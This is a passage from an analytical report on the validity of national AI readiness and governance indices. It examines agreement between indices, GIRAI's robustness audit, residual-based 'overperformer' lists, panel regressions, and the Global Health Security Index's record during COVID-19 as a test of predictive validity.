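The difference in years does not by itself explain how closely the indices agree. Levy Yeyati used AGILE's 2025 edition, the 2024 editions of GIRAI and Tortoise, and the IMF's 2023 data. GIRAI's frameworks score is one year away from both the IMF's score and AGILE's, but its correlation is 0.73 with the IMF's and 0.27 with AGILE's. Timing could still affect some countries. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so it could raise members' AGILE scores but not their 2023 IMF scores.

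Levy Yeyati labels the Oxford data 2023, but he probably used a later edition. He gives the United States 87.03 and Estonia 72.62, whereas the 2023 edition has 84.80 and 70.86.

The remaining explanation is that the scores measure different things. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that a country can have strong technical capacity but few AI rules, or detailed legal duties but an agency without the staff to apply them. Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act lets the government request information, issue guidance and disclose noncompliance, but it sets no fines for companies. The Act would raise Japan's score in an index that counts AI laws, but a survey of executives might not reflect it.

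The IMF's score is at the other extreme. In the presentation *Responsible AI Readiness Index*, Guite (2024), an official of the Indian Economic Service, objects that the score is based mainly on perception surveys and leaves out existing AI laws. He scored 175 countries on their AI laws and policies, and 48 per cent got zero. Those countries can't be identified from the IMF's score, because a government with no AI policy still gets a rating for its general effectiveness.

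A World Bank blog post reports that regulation and ethics is the top driver of overperformance on the IMF index, meaning a score higher than a country's economic complexity would predict. The post concludes that poorer countries also need adaptive legal frameworks and ethical governance structures. That may be good advice, but the regulation and ethics score consists of general opinions about government and business law. It also makes up a quarter of the index whose results it is supposed to explain.

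Differences in the concepts the indices measure can't fully explain why they disagree. GIRAI's frameworks scores and AGILE's instruments scores both come from AI policy documents, so they should be close, but their correlation is only 0.27. The coefficients in GIRAI's first edition may have pulled its scores towards general institutional quality. The scoring rules also differ. AGILE gives full marks for a comprehensive AI law, while GIRAI's first edition looked for frameworks on each of 19 topics.

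According to Campbell and Fiske, two measures of a trait may disagree because neither method is adequate, because one measures something else, or because the trait is not a single thing. The table fits the last explanation best. Oxford's and the IMF's scores mostly reflect how well a state is run, while AGILE's and Tortoise's reflect how active its government is on AI, and a country can easily do well on one but not the other. Regulatory capacity requires both, along with powers and staff that none of the six scores measures directly.

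### Is governance distinct from infrastructure?

The discriminant test requires correlations between one index's governance scores and another's infrastructure scores. Levy Yeyati groups his tables by topic, so they leave out most of these correlations.

| | IMF: regulation and ethics | IMF: digital infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Oxford: governance and ethics** | 0.85 | not reported |
| **Oxford: infrastructure** | not reported | 0.92 |

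If governance is a distinct trait, the two missing figures should be clearly below 0.85. He does report one figure that is close to a missing one. Oxford's score for digital capacity, which *Data Critique* lists under the government pillar, correlates at 0.83 with the IMF's digital infrastructure score. That is nearly as high as the agreement between Oxford and the IMF on governance, although a government's digital capacity is closer to infrastructure than its ethics rules are.

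In a sample of every tenth country in Oxford's 2023 ranking, from the Netherlands in 10th place to Eritrea in 190th, scores on the government pillar have a correlation of 0.82 with scores on the data and infrastructure pillar. With only 19 countries, the confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 0.9, so the true correlation could be somewhat above or below the 0.85 correlation for governance across indices.

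By Campbell and Fiske's standard, two indices' governance scores should agree clearly more than one index's scores for different traits do, and on this evidence they don't. Oxford's government score might measure a real ability well, but it can barely be told apart from a measure of computers, data and connections, which is how the test of social intelligence failed.

Oxford's government and data and infrastructure pillars rank India and Switzerland in opposite orders. India scores 75 for government and 63 for data and infrastructure, while Switzerland scores 57 and 85. Only countries whose scores diverge like this can show whether a governance score contains information of its own, and they are a minority in the sample.

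Levy Yeyati's tables also show less agreement about governance than about infrastructure, although each comparison uses a different set of five indices. The average correlation is 0.49 between the governance scores of Oxford, the IMF, GIRAI (frameworks), AGILE (instruments) and Tortoise, and 0.62 between the infrastructure scores of Oxford, the IMF, Tortoise, Stanford and the OECD. Compilers mostly measure infrastructure by counting the same cables and subscriptions, but they have no common definition of good AI governance.

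### GIRAI's statistical audit

GIRAI is the only one of these indices with a published range for every country's rank. Adeleke and colleagues commissioned what they call an independent audit, though they don't name the auditor. It used a tool from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to recalculate the 2026 ranking in 47 ways:

- 42 versions combine seven ways of rescaling the indicators, three sets of pillar weights (GIRAI's own, equal and random) and two kinds of average (arithmetic and geometric).
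- Four versions discard the scores and combine only each country's ranks on the indicators.
- One version compares countries in pairs, pillar by pillar, like a tournament.

The published ranges use only 15 of the 47 versions, the ones with linear rescaling and arithmetic averages, which are closest to GIRAI's own method. They leave out each country's highest and lowest rank among those 15. They also exclude the versions with geometric averages, which changed the ranking most. Adeleke and colleagues argue that limiting the versions this way keeps the ranges consistent with the method they chose. It also makes the ranges narrower than the full set of 47 would.

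Even so, only 65.2 per cent of countries, or 88 of 135, move ten places or fewer. Some of the others move much further.

| Country | Published rank | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6 to 11 |
| United States | 27 | 21 to 33 |
| China | 42 | 40 to 72 |
| North Macedonia | 58 | 31 to 62 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48 to 79 |
| South Sudan | 135 | 135 to 135 |

China's published rank is near the best end of its range, and South Africa's is near the worst. The weights probably explain this. GIRAI gives AI policy 60 per cent of the total and civil society engagement 10 per cent, while equal weights give each a third. Equal weights lower the rank of countries whose scores come mainly from government documents and raise the rank of those with active campaign groups and less policy. Whether South Africa is 48th or 77th depends on how much civil society should count,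 which can't be settled statistically.

### Passing an audit while measuring the wrong thing

Every version in the audit uses the same indicators, so the audit can test whether the ranking depends on how the compilers combined their data, but not whether they collected the right data. If the fraudulent reading test that secretly recorded children's height also recorded their shoe size and arm length, reweighting the three measurements would hardly change the order of the children. The test would easily pass a robustness audit, although it would contain no information about reading beyond what the children's ages provide.

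An index even becomes more robust as its parts become more redundant. Suppose that GIRAI's three pillars vary equally and that every pair of them has the same correlation, c. Changing the weights from 60, 10 and 30 per cent to a third each gives new scores whose correlation with the old ones is

√[(c + (1 − c) × 0.333) ÷ (c + (1 − c) × 0.46)]

If c is 0.9, the result is 0.99 and the ranking barely changes, but if c is 0.3, the result is 0.93 and many countries in the middle of the ranking change places. An index whose pillars all follow income would therefore look more robust than one whose pillars measure different things. GIRAI's wide ranges partly reflect differences in what its three pillars measure.

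In a smaller check of this kind, the IMF replaced its simple averages with principal component analysis, which weights indicators by how strongly they vary together, and found equivalent results. This suggests that the choice of weights matters little, but it is also what one would expect if most of the indicators rise with income.

The GIRAI audit also tests coherence by checking whether indicators are positively but not too strongly correlated. This test flagged low-carbon electricity, which hardly correlates with the rule of law. It would also flag a good measure of AI inspection if poor countries scored as well on it as rich ones, but would pass another indicator of general prosperity.

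A stable ranking within one index also can't settle its disagreement with another. The GIRAI ranges for the United States and China don't overlap, so the United States stays ahead under nearly all of the linear versions. In AGILE, the two countries are nearly tied. Reweighting GIRAI can't explain that difference, because the indices collect different facts about each country.

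## What is left of a score once income is removed?

One way to remove income from a score is to predict the score from the country's income and then take the residual, which is how far the actual score lies above or below the prediction. World Bank research has used a version of this method to identify governments that do better on AI than their economies would suggest. A small model shows how much we can learn about regulatory capacity from a residual, and which unknown quantities that depends on.

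### Two indices with the same correlation

Suppose a country's score S has three parts:

S = aY + bC + e

Y is income, C is regulatory capacity and e is random error. Y and C both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and r is the correlation between them. The weight a is the bias. If a is 0.5, a country one standard deviation richer than another scores 0.5 higher even when the two states are equally capable. The correlation between score and income is then

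(a + br) ÷ √(a² + b² + 2abr + error variance)

If a biased index has a = 0.5, b = 0.5 and an error variance of 0.10, and r is 0.8, the numerator is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The terms under the square root sum to 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 1, so the correlation is 0.9.

Suppose instead that the index is fair, with a = 0 and b = 0.947, that the error variance is again about 0.10, and that r is 0.95. The numerator is 0.947 × 0.95 ≈ 0.9, and the terms under the root again add up to about 1. The correlation is therefore also about 0.9, even though this index gives rich countries no bonus.

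The scores and incomes alone give two quantities, the spread of the scores and their correlation with income. The model has four unknowns, so many combinations of values fit. For example, if a = 0.9, b = 0.3 and r = 0, capacity is unrelated to income, yet the score's correlation with income is still 0.9. The IMF index, whose correlation with income is at least 0.88, could be close to any of these combinations.

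### What the residual contains

The best straight-line prediction of the score from income is (a + br) × Y. Subtracting it from the score gives

residual = aY + bC + e − (a + br)Y = b(C − rY) + e

Removing income cancels the bias aY, which is the attraction of the method. The remaining score consists of C − rY, a country's capacity beyond what its income would predict, and all of the random error.

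Once income is removed from the biased index, capacity contributes a variance of 0.5² × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.09 and error contributes 0.10, so capacity accounts for only 0.09 ÷ 0.19, or about 47 per cent, of the residual variance. The fair index gives almost the same result, so we can't tell from the residuals which index is biased.

| | Biased index | Fair index |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on income, a | 0.5 | 0 |
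| Weight on capacity, b | 0.5 | 0.947 |
| Correlation of capacity with income, r | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Correlation of score with income | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Variance of the residual | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Share of that variance due to capacity | 47% | 46% |
| R² when income alone predicts capacity | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| R² when income and the score predict capacity | 0.81 | 0.95 |

In the last two rows, adding the biased index to GDP per capita raises the R² for capacity by 17 points, while adding the fair one raises it by fewer than 5. An index that is unfair to poor countries can therefore still be worth consulting, even when a fair one adds little to GDP per capita.

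With a capacity share of 47 per cent, the residual is a poor guide to individual countries. If capacity, income and error all follow normal distributions, about a quarter of the countries with positive residuals have less capacity than their income predicts. Averaging four indices like the biased one would cut the error variance to 0.025 and raise the capacity share to 78 per cent if their errors were independent. But the IMF and Oxford Insights indices share sources, so they probably share some errors too.

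The residual also measures capacity relative to income. When r is 0.8, a country with capacity 2 and income 2 has a residual of 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. A country with capacity 0.8 and income 0.5 has the same residual, although its state is far less capable. A development agency looking for good examples among poor countries might want that comparison. Someone asking whether a regulator could inspect a large AI developer would instead want to know the country's level of capacity.

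### Mandon's overperformers

Mandon applied a version of this method to the IMF index, using economic complexity instead of income. He rescaled his complexity measure, which covers exports and research, from 0 to 1 and fitted a straight line:

predicted score = α + β × complexity

Mandon chose α and β to minimize the sum of squared errors, weighting each country's squared error by its population. India has about 100 times as many people as Rwanda, so missing India's score by 0.02 adds as much to the total as missing Rwanda's by 0.2. This makes it hard for India to lie far above or below the line for poorer countries. Mandon reports that dropping the weights leaves the list of overperformers unchanged.

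A country makes the list if its score exceeds both its predicted score and a minimum for its income group, set at the group's typical score. The minimum is 0.7 for high-income countries, 0.5 for upper-middle-income countries and 0.4 for the rest. Ten high-income, seven upper-middle-income and seven poorer countries make the list.

| Country | Score | Predicted | Margin | Overperformer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
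| Kazakhstan | 0.552 | 0.392 | +0.160 | Yes |
| Singapore | 0.801 | 0.660 | +0.141 | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.628 | 0.500 | +0.128 | No |
| Mali | 0.296 | 0.223 | +0.073 | No |
| Rwanda | 0.437 | 0.388 | +0.049 | Yes |
| Ghana | 0.425 | 0.394 | +0.031 | Yes |
| Japan | 0.733 | 0.720 | +0.013 | Yes |
| United States | 0.771 | 0.803 | −0.032 | No |

The minimum score of 0.7 strongly affects which countries make the list. The United Arab Emirates beats its prediction by nearly ten times Japan's margin but falls below the cut-off. Rwanda is the only low-income country on the list, although Mali, Burkina Faso and Togo, also low-income, all beat their predictions by more. AI policy is an unlikely explanation for Mali's result. A straight line probably fits badly at the bottom of the scale, where several countries have complexity scores close to zero.

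Mandon's published predictions also depend on income group, with one line for high-income countries, one for upper-middle-income countries and one for everybody else. Ghana and Oman have the same complexity score, 0.255, but Ghana's predicted score is 0.394 and Oman's is 0.424. On Oman's line, Ghana's margin would be 0.001 and Rwanda's would fall below 0.02. Singapore is already on the high-income line, and Kazakhstan's margin would stay large on any of the three.

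Mandon describes the overperformers' scores as statistically significantly higher than their predictions. This is weak evidence of real overperformance, because he chose these countries for scoring above the fitted line. If scores were just complexity plus random noise, roughly half of all countries would still land above the line, and those countries would easily pass such a test.

The data also have two smaller problems. An appendix table labels Brazil, Georgia, Kenya, Kyrgyzstan and Lebanon as overperformers, although they score below their predictions, and leaves out China, India and Malaysia, which the text counts as overperformers. The scores in the table support the text. Mandon also downloaded the IMF data in November 2024, according to the World Bank's replication record, a month before the IMF withdrew the overall scores of Afghanistan, Taiwan and Uzbekistan. All three are in his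 sample, but none is an overperformer, so the effect is probably slight.

### Complexity in place of income

Removing complexity from a score doesn't remove income. Imagine an index that measures only income, and suppose income has a correlation of 0.8 with complexity. With both variables standardized, the residual is income − 0.8 × complexity, and its correlation with income is √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6. This index would therefore still produce a list of overperformers, made up of countries that are richer than their exports and research suggest, such as those that depend on oil or minerals.

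Several countries in Mandon's data fit that description. Kazakhstan has the largest margin of the 125 countries, and the United Arab Emirates, Mongolia, Azerbaijan and Oman have margins above 0.1. Oil money can buy phone lines, servers and broadband, which the IMF index counts. But Iraq, Libya and Venezuela also export oil and score well below their predictions, so oil money isn't the whole explanation. Fitting separate lines by income group removes some of the remaining income effect, but countries within a group still differ a lot in wealth.

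Mandon's search for predictors of the IMF score shows how easily another variable can take income's place. It gives each variable a probability of belonging in the best model, which was 99.8 per cent for life expectancy in 1960 and 0.5 per cent for GDP per capita in 1960. Income in 1960 was surely relevant, but richer countries had longer life expectancy, and once a model includes one of the two, the other adds little.

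Complexity also overlaps with the index it is used to predict. The complexity measure uses research papers, and the IMF counts scientific publications on frontier technologies under innovation. A government that built up its universities would raise both its actual and predicted scores, and the residual would show only the difference between them.

### Is readiness a policy choice?

*AI readiness is a policy choice*, a World Bank blog post in which Mandon presents his findings to policymakers, interprets the residuals boldly. He writes that scores above the line "reveal the fingerprints of deliberate policy choices". His main examples are Rwanda and Ghana, which have each set up a Responsible AI Office and passed privacy laws in line with international standards. He advises governments to put governance before infrastructure, since a small AI office and a privacy law cost little.

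Some of what remains seems to reflect what governments have done. Singapore, which scores far above what its income predicts, has published a model framework for AI governance, launched a testing toolkit called AI Verify and had a national AI strategy since 2019. Rwanda also does well in a second index, Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index 2023*, where it scored 68 on the government pillar, above New Zealand's 52 and South Africa's 38. An advantage that appears in two indices is less likely to be an accident, although both use the WGI.

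Ghana scores slightly higher on the IMF index than its income predicts, but this surplus depends on which line Mandon uses. It also doesn't appear in Oxford's ranking, where Ghana placed 141st of 193 countries overall and scored 35 on the government pillar. Random error would explain the surplus as well as policy would.

A Responsible AI Office can't raise a country's IMF score directly, because the index doesn't record whether a country has one. The regulation dimension's only question about the law comes from the World Economic Forum's survey of executives. As of 2023, that survey had last appeared in 2019, so the answers must date from that year or earlier. Ghana published its AI strategy in 2022 and Rwanda its national AI policy in 2023, too late to influence those answers.

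The post's claim that regulation is the top driver of overperformance at every income level is based on each dimension's share of the overperformers' total score. Regulation has the largest share among high-income overperformers, at 27.9 per cent, and among the poorest group, at 30.1 per cent. But among upper-middle-income overperformers, digital infrastructure has the largest share, at 28.8 per cent, compared with 24.5 per cent for regulation. A share of the total also doesn't show why a country beat its predicted score. If regulation scores were high everywhere, regulation would also have a large share in countries that scored below their prediction.

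Mandon's explanation of Rwanda's result in the working paper is more convincing than the one about AI offices. He points to effective tax collection, well-organised donors, centralised decision-making and a business-friendly environment. These are features of the state as a whole, and they developed over decades. If they explain the margin, the residual reflects real capacity, but a general kind that a government can't acquire by opening an office.

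A country can also score higher than its income predicts by publishing policies that add no capacity. In a 2026 revision of his paper, Levy Yeyati warns that readiness indices may encourage countries to "invest for the index" instead of building real capability. This matters less for the IMF index than for GIRAI or Oxford's, which give points for published policy. On those two indices, a poor country with a large positive residual might have a capable government, or it might just have published many policies.

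### Capacity that makes countries rich

States that enforce contracts, collect taxes and run competent agencies probably grow faster, and after fifty years they are richer partly as a result. Economists disagree about how large this effect is. If it is large, removing income from a score, as the model above does, also removes some of the capacity that produced the income.

Suppose two countries start equally poor, and one builds a good civil service, which raises its capacity by 1 and, over a generation, its income by 1 as well. With r at 0.8, its predicted capacity rises by 0.8, so its residual rises by only 0.2. The other four fifths of the improvement is attributed to income, even though the reform caused it. Singapore may be an example, since its margin of 0.141 excludes the capacity predicted from the sophisticated economy its institutions helped create.

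Removing income from the score may underrate states whose competence made them rich, although leaving it in may overrate rich states. When r is 0.95, as in the fair index, removing income discards 90 per cent of the variation in capacity, and no calculation on the same scores and incomes can recover it.

### Changes within one country

Studies that follow the same countries for several years avoid part of this problem. A fixed-effects model subtracts each country's own average from its scores, which removes anything constant, including a long history of wealth. It tests whether the outcome was better than usual in the years when a country's readiness score was higher than usual. A random-effects model also uses the differences between countries, so its results again reflect differences in wealth.

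| Countries and years | AI score | Outcome | Random effects | Fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97, yearly 2021–2024 | Oxford Insights | Chandler Good Government Index | 0.0039 | −0.0008* |
| 170, in 2020, 2022 and 2024 | Oxford Insights | UN E-Government Development Index | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 36, in 2018, 2020 and 2022 | Stanford vibrancy | UN E-Government Development Index | 2.55 | 0.24* |

*Not distinguishable from zero at the 5 per cent level. The rows use different scales, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.*

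The first row comes from Zakharkina (2025), *Does Government AI Readiness Improve Good Governance?*, which measures governance with the Chandler Institute of Governance's general rating of government, scored from 0 to 1. A score 10 points higher on Oxford's index is associated with a rating 0.039 higher with random effects, but 0.008 lower with fixed effects for country and year. The second estimate is well within the range of chance, so the study gives no evidence that governments improved on this measure as their readiness scores rose between 2021 and 2024.

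In Zakharkina's model, lasting differences between countries also account for about 90 per cent of the variation that readiness does not explain. In a Hausman test, the two estimates differed by far more than chance would produce. This happens when countries' lasting characteristics are correlated with their readiness scores, and national wealth is an obvious candidate for such a characteristic.

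Four years is a short time for a government to improve, and fixed-effects estimates are sensitive to error in the scores. Oxford's scores in this panel have a standard deviation of about 16 points, or a variance of about 250. Random error with a variance of 4 in each year's score would hardly affect comparisons between countries. But if a country's true readiness also varies from year to year with a variance of only 4, half of the year-to-year variance in its score would be error, and the fixed-effects estimate would be about half its true size. The study could therefore have missed a modest benefit. It does rule out treating the cross-country correlation as the benefit a country would get from raising its score, at least over a few years.

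The second row looks more favorable to the indices. Spivakovskyy, Kesoyan and colleagues (2026), in *E-government development*, found that a rise in a country's readiness score goes with a rise in its UN e-government score. They transformed both variables mathematically, so the estimate of 0.17 is not measured in points. It is about six times its standard error, and they conclude that domestic reforms drive progress in e-government more than inherited advantages do.

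That conclusion depends on a calculation that seems to have gone wrong. The paper uses Mundlak's method, which adds each country's average readiness to the random-effects model to separate changes over time from lasting differences between countries. In a panel with the same years for every country, the estimate for changes over time must equal the fixed-effects estimate. It does in the 36-country panel, where both are 0.24. In the 170-country panel it is 0.35, the same as in the ordinary random-effects model, when it should equal the fixed-effects estimate of 0.17.

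The paper also reports a fixed-effects coefficient for the country averages, which should be impossible because a fixed-effects model drops any variable that never changes within a country. The averages were probably attached to the wrong rows. The data summary gives 2003 as the earliest year in a panel that starts in 2020, which also suggests a merging error.

The finding that lasting differences between countries don't matter is unreliable. In the 36-country panel, where the calculation works, countries with consistently higher AI vibrancy tend to have better e-government, but changes in a country's vibrancy over time are not associated with changes in its e-government. When Spivakovskyy and colleagues added year effects to that panel, the fixed-effects estimate went from 0.24 to −0.41, and neither value is distinguishable from zero.

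Year effects matter because e-government spread almost everywhere after 2020. If readiness scores rose in the same period, the two would move together in most countries even if they were unrelated. The text describes a model with year effects for the 170 countries, but the main tables report none. Neither panel controls for GDP, which Spivakovskyy and colleagues list as a limitation. Fixed effects remove a country's usual level of income but not its income growth, which can pay for broadband and online services at the same time.

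### Is the outcome already in the score?

The bigger problem with the e-government result is that the two indices share ingredients. The technical appendix to the United Nations' *2024 UN E-Government Survey* (2024) shows that the e-government index consists of three component indices, for online services, telecommunications infrastructure and human capital. Oxford's 2023 edition used the first two as indicators. Their weights follow from the way Oxford averaged indicators within dimensions, dimensions within pillars, and pillars within the total:

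online services: 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 2.8 per cent

telecommunications infrastructure: 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/5 = 2.2 per cent

Together they make up 5 per cent of the Oxford score. Mobile subscriptions and household internet access, which overlap closely with the UN's telecommunications index, add another 4.4 per cent. *Data Critique* also lists that index as a source for Oxford's 2024 edition, the last in the panel.

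Five per cent sounds harmless, and in a comparison between countries it nearly is. Changes over time are much smaller, so a shared ingredient can make up more of them. Suppose the two UN components typically move together by 15 points between surveys, and the rest of the Oxford score moves the total by 3 points for unrelated reasons. The UN components then move the total by 0.75 points, and the correlation between changes in the Oxford score and changes in the UN components is

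0.75 ÷ √(0.75² + 3²) = 0.24

In this example AI readiness has no effect on e-government, yet with 170 countries and three surveys, a correlation of 0.24 would look highly significant. The figures are invented, so they don't prove that overlap explains the published 0.17, but that estimate can't count as evidence of an effect until somebody recalculates it without the shared indicators.

Overlapping sources are less worrying for Zakharkina's study. Oxford's index included several WGI ratings in those years, and a general rating of government might well draw on similar sources. But overlap would push the fixed-effects estimate up, and hers is slightly below zero, so it can't explain why she found no benefit.

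Both studies also assume that a country's score changes only when the country does, but the measures themselves have changed. Oxford's *Government AI Readiness Index 2020* (Shearer, Stirling and Pasquarelli, 2020) used a new method with 33 indicators, and the 2024 edition had 40. The 2023 edition replaced four indicators, including access to cloud providers, which gave way to the number of top-500 supercomputers. On the outcome side, the United Nations' *E-Government Survey 2024* (2024) added a subindex of e-government literacy. Year effects would absorb the average effect of such changes, but not the differences between countries that a new indicator helps and those it hurts.

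Estimates used to fill in missing data add to the problem. Oxford Insights named 26 countries, including Libya, Liechtenstein and Tonga, whose 2023 scores contained more than 40 per cent estimated data. The estimates are averages from similar countries, so a country's score can rise because those countries improved.

The break is much wider in the 2025 edition. China rose from 23rd in 2024 to 8th, which Iida and colleagues attribute to growing evidence of its capabilities. Part of the rise may come from the new method, but in a panel extended to 2025, all of it would count as a change in China.

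## Do high scores predict what governments actually do?

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts later performance. For a governance index, that performance is what a government does when something goes wrong, including how soon officials find out and whether anyone obeys their orders.

COVID-19 put most governments through the same emergency at the same time, which AI has not yet done. The pandemic began just after the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security released the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, a ranking of countries' readiness for epidemics, in October 2019. The index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 in six categories: prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", which covers politics, infrastructure and public confidence. The United States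 ranked first.

### Preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths

Countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security index tended to report more deaths per million in the first half of 2020, with a correlation of 0.31 (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*). The Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a World Health Organization (WHO) assessment of similar abilities, had a correlation of 0.37 with deaths. The two measures had a correlation of 0.82 with each other. Close agreement between indices, like that between Oxford Insights and the IMF, therefore doesn't show that either predicts outcomes.

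Reported deaths are a poor outcome measure, however. A country that tests widely and records causes of death carefully will report more COVID-19 deaths than one that does neither. Rich countries also have older populations, and COVID-19 mostly killed older people. Both factors make high-scoring countries look worse at handling the pandemic than they were.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both across 183 countries. They used excess deaths, the number above what a normal period would bring, as estimated for 2020 and 2021 by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle. They then allowed for age:

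comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over age groups of (US COVID-19 death rate × country's population)

Suppose two countries of 10 million people each have 20,000 excess deaths, and the American rates are 0.5 deaths per 1,000 people under 65 and 15 per 1,000 above that age. If 20 per cent of the first country's people are over 65, its expected deaths are 4,000 + 30,000 = 34,000, and the ratio of excess to expected deaths is 0.59. If only 4 per cent of the second country's people are over 65, its expected deaths are 4,800 + 6,000 = 10,800, and the ratio is 1.85. Both countries have the same death toll per head, but the younger one did about three times worse after adjusting for age.

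The correlation between GHS scores and excess mortality was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it. Countries with higher scores therefore tended to have lower excess mortality after the adjustment, but the link is moderate and accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation.

Much of the association between the index and mortality remained after controlling for income. A score five points higher was associated with a mortality ratio 0.29 lower without the control and 0.21 lower with it. On these figures, the index contained information that GDP per capita did not. However, Ledesma and colleagues say only that they controlled for GDP per capita. If they entered it in dollars, the score may still reflect some of the effect of income.

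The result also depends on the source of the excess-death estimates. The correlation found with IHME's estimates disappeared with those from WHO or *The Economist*. In countries scoring below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times WHO's. Most countries in sub-Saharan Africa and much of Asia lack complete death records, so all three groups predict deaths there from other national characteristics. If IHME's predictors reflect the quality of government or health care, its model may have created part of the correlation, just as filling gaps in an AI index with income-group averages creates part of the index's correlation with income.

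Ledesma and colleagues prefer IHME because the other two rely more on reported deaths, which can be far too low. One survey in Zambia found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that IHME's numbers are right. Three of the eight researchers worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-publishes the index, although the paper did report the results that went against the index.

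### Why other studies found no link

In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (*The Lancet*, 2022), Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues also used IHME data, for 177 countries, but reached a different answer. They split deaths into infections per person and the infection-fatality ratio (the share of infected people who die). They adjusted infections for income, season, altitude and population density, among other things, and fatality for age, income, body weight and various health risks. Neither the GHS Index nor the JEE, nor their components, predicted either outcome. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all scored low but kept infections and fatality low.

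Trust was a better predictor of infections. If the associations were causal, raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut global infections by about 40 per cent. Lower corruption was also associated with fewer infections.

Part of the disagreement may come from the order of the calculations. Bollyky and colleagues first removed from the outcome whatever income and the other factors could predict, then compared the remainder with the unadjusted index score, which still contained its own link with income. For a single control, this procedure shrinks the estimate:

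slope from two steps = slope from one joint regression × (1 − r²)

If the correlation r between the index and income is 0.7, the estimate falls to about half its proper size. Ledesma and colleagues avoided this by putting the index and income in the same regression. Shrinkage can't erase a strong link, but a moderate one, once shrunk, could miss the strict significance threshold that Bollyky and colleagues set because they were testing 28 indicators.

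The newest study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* by Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), uses the best mortality records but covers the fewest countries. They included the 59 countries with index scores and unbroken monthly death records from 2015 to 2024, and compared deaths with the trend from 2015 to 2019. In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher GHS scores had lower excess mortality. But when they separated advanced economies from emerging ones, the link weakened and was not statistically significant in most years.

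| Study | Countries | Outcome | Treatment of income | Does a higher score go with a better outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bollyky and colleagues | 177 | Infections and fatality ratio, to September 2021 | Removed from the outcome first | No |
| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 | Age-adjusted excess deaths, 2020–2021 | In the same regression | Yes with IHME data, no with WHO or *Economist* data |
| Jang and colleagues | 59 | Excess deaths against trend, 2020–2024 | Two groups of economies | Yes overall in 2020 and 2021, mostly no within groups |

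Jang and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect a country's broader structural capacity and predict little among countries with similar economies. This is close to the view that AI indices really measure national income. Scores vary only about an eighth less within each group of similar economies than across the whole sample, so the narrower range can't explain much of the drop in predictive power. Small group sizes might explain it, since each group has at most a few dozen countries and a modest effect would be hard to detect. The sample also leaves out most poor countries.

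### A general rating beat the specialised index

Ledesma and colleagues also correlated each part of the GHS Index with the mortality ratio.

| Part of the GHS Index, 2021 | Correlation with mortality ratio |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Risk environment (whole category) | −0.59 |
| Whole index | −0.39 |
| National emergency plan | −0.23 |
| Exercises to rehearse response plans | −0.12 |
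| Real-time disease surveillance | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |

A single general rating, government effectiveness, predicted deaths better than the whole index did. Its coefficient was −0.21 both before and after controlling for GDP per capita, so the rating reflected more than wealth. The risk environment was the only category still linked to mortality when WHO and *Economist* figures were used instead. Raters for the 2021 edition could have marked governments down for a bad first year of the pandemic, but the 2019 edition gave nearly the same results.

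This is the best evidence so far that general ratings of institutions, which several AI indices incorporate, reflect more than a halo effect. It is not conclusive, because Bollyky and colleagues also tested a government effectiveness rating and found no significant association with infections or fatality. The evidence does not show that a specialised index adds much either. Having a national emergency plan was weakly associated with mortality, and the association was no longer distinguishable from zero after controlling for income.

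The United States led the GHS Index, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries had a lower mortality ratio. Ledesma and colleagues point to conflicting state policies, early rules that delayed testing and mixed public messages. The United States ranked only 30th of the 57 on the index's risk environment category, which covers such weaknesses.

Geography also mattered. PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, reports that its research supports the index as a predictor for non-island countries. Several island states did well despite low scores because they could close their borders, an advantage the index barely recorded. An AI index could miss something equally decisive, such as whether a regulator has legal authority over the largest developers.

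### Does the pandemic test apply to AI?

The problem of under-reporting applies here too. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries recorded deaths more fully. Before they corrected for under-reporting and age, higher preparedness was associated with slightly more deaths (a rate ratio of 1.03). After the corrections, it was associated with about 10 per cent fewer (0.90).

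AI incidents probably work the same way, since an active press or a reporting requirement leads to more of them being recorded. A simple correlation between AI governance scores and recorded incidents could then make the best regulators look the worst. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges "persistent gaps in measurement" in its chapter on responsible AI, and there is no equivalent of excess deaths to reveal the missing cases.

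Other features of the pandemic have no counterpart in AI regulation. The virus reached almost every country within months, nearly every government wanted fewer deaths, and deaths could be counted. AI regulators don't share one goal, and their activity is hard to interpret. A country with no fines for unlawful AI might have companies that comply, a weak law or an agency with no investigators. Even with a perfect count of penalties, researchers couldn't tell these apart without knowing how many violations there were.

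Studies by Zakharkina and Spivakovskyy and colleagues followed AI readiness scores over several years but used other indices as the outcome, so they did not test the scores against investigations, penalties or incident handling. GIRAI's researchers collect evidence about implementation, which comes closer to showing what governments actually do.

### Policy on paper and in practice

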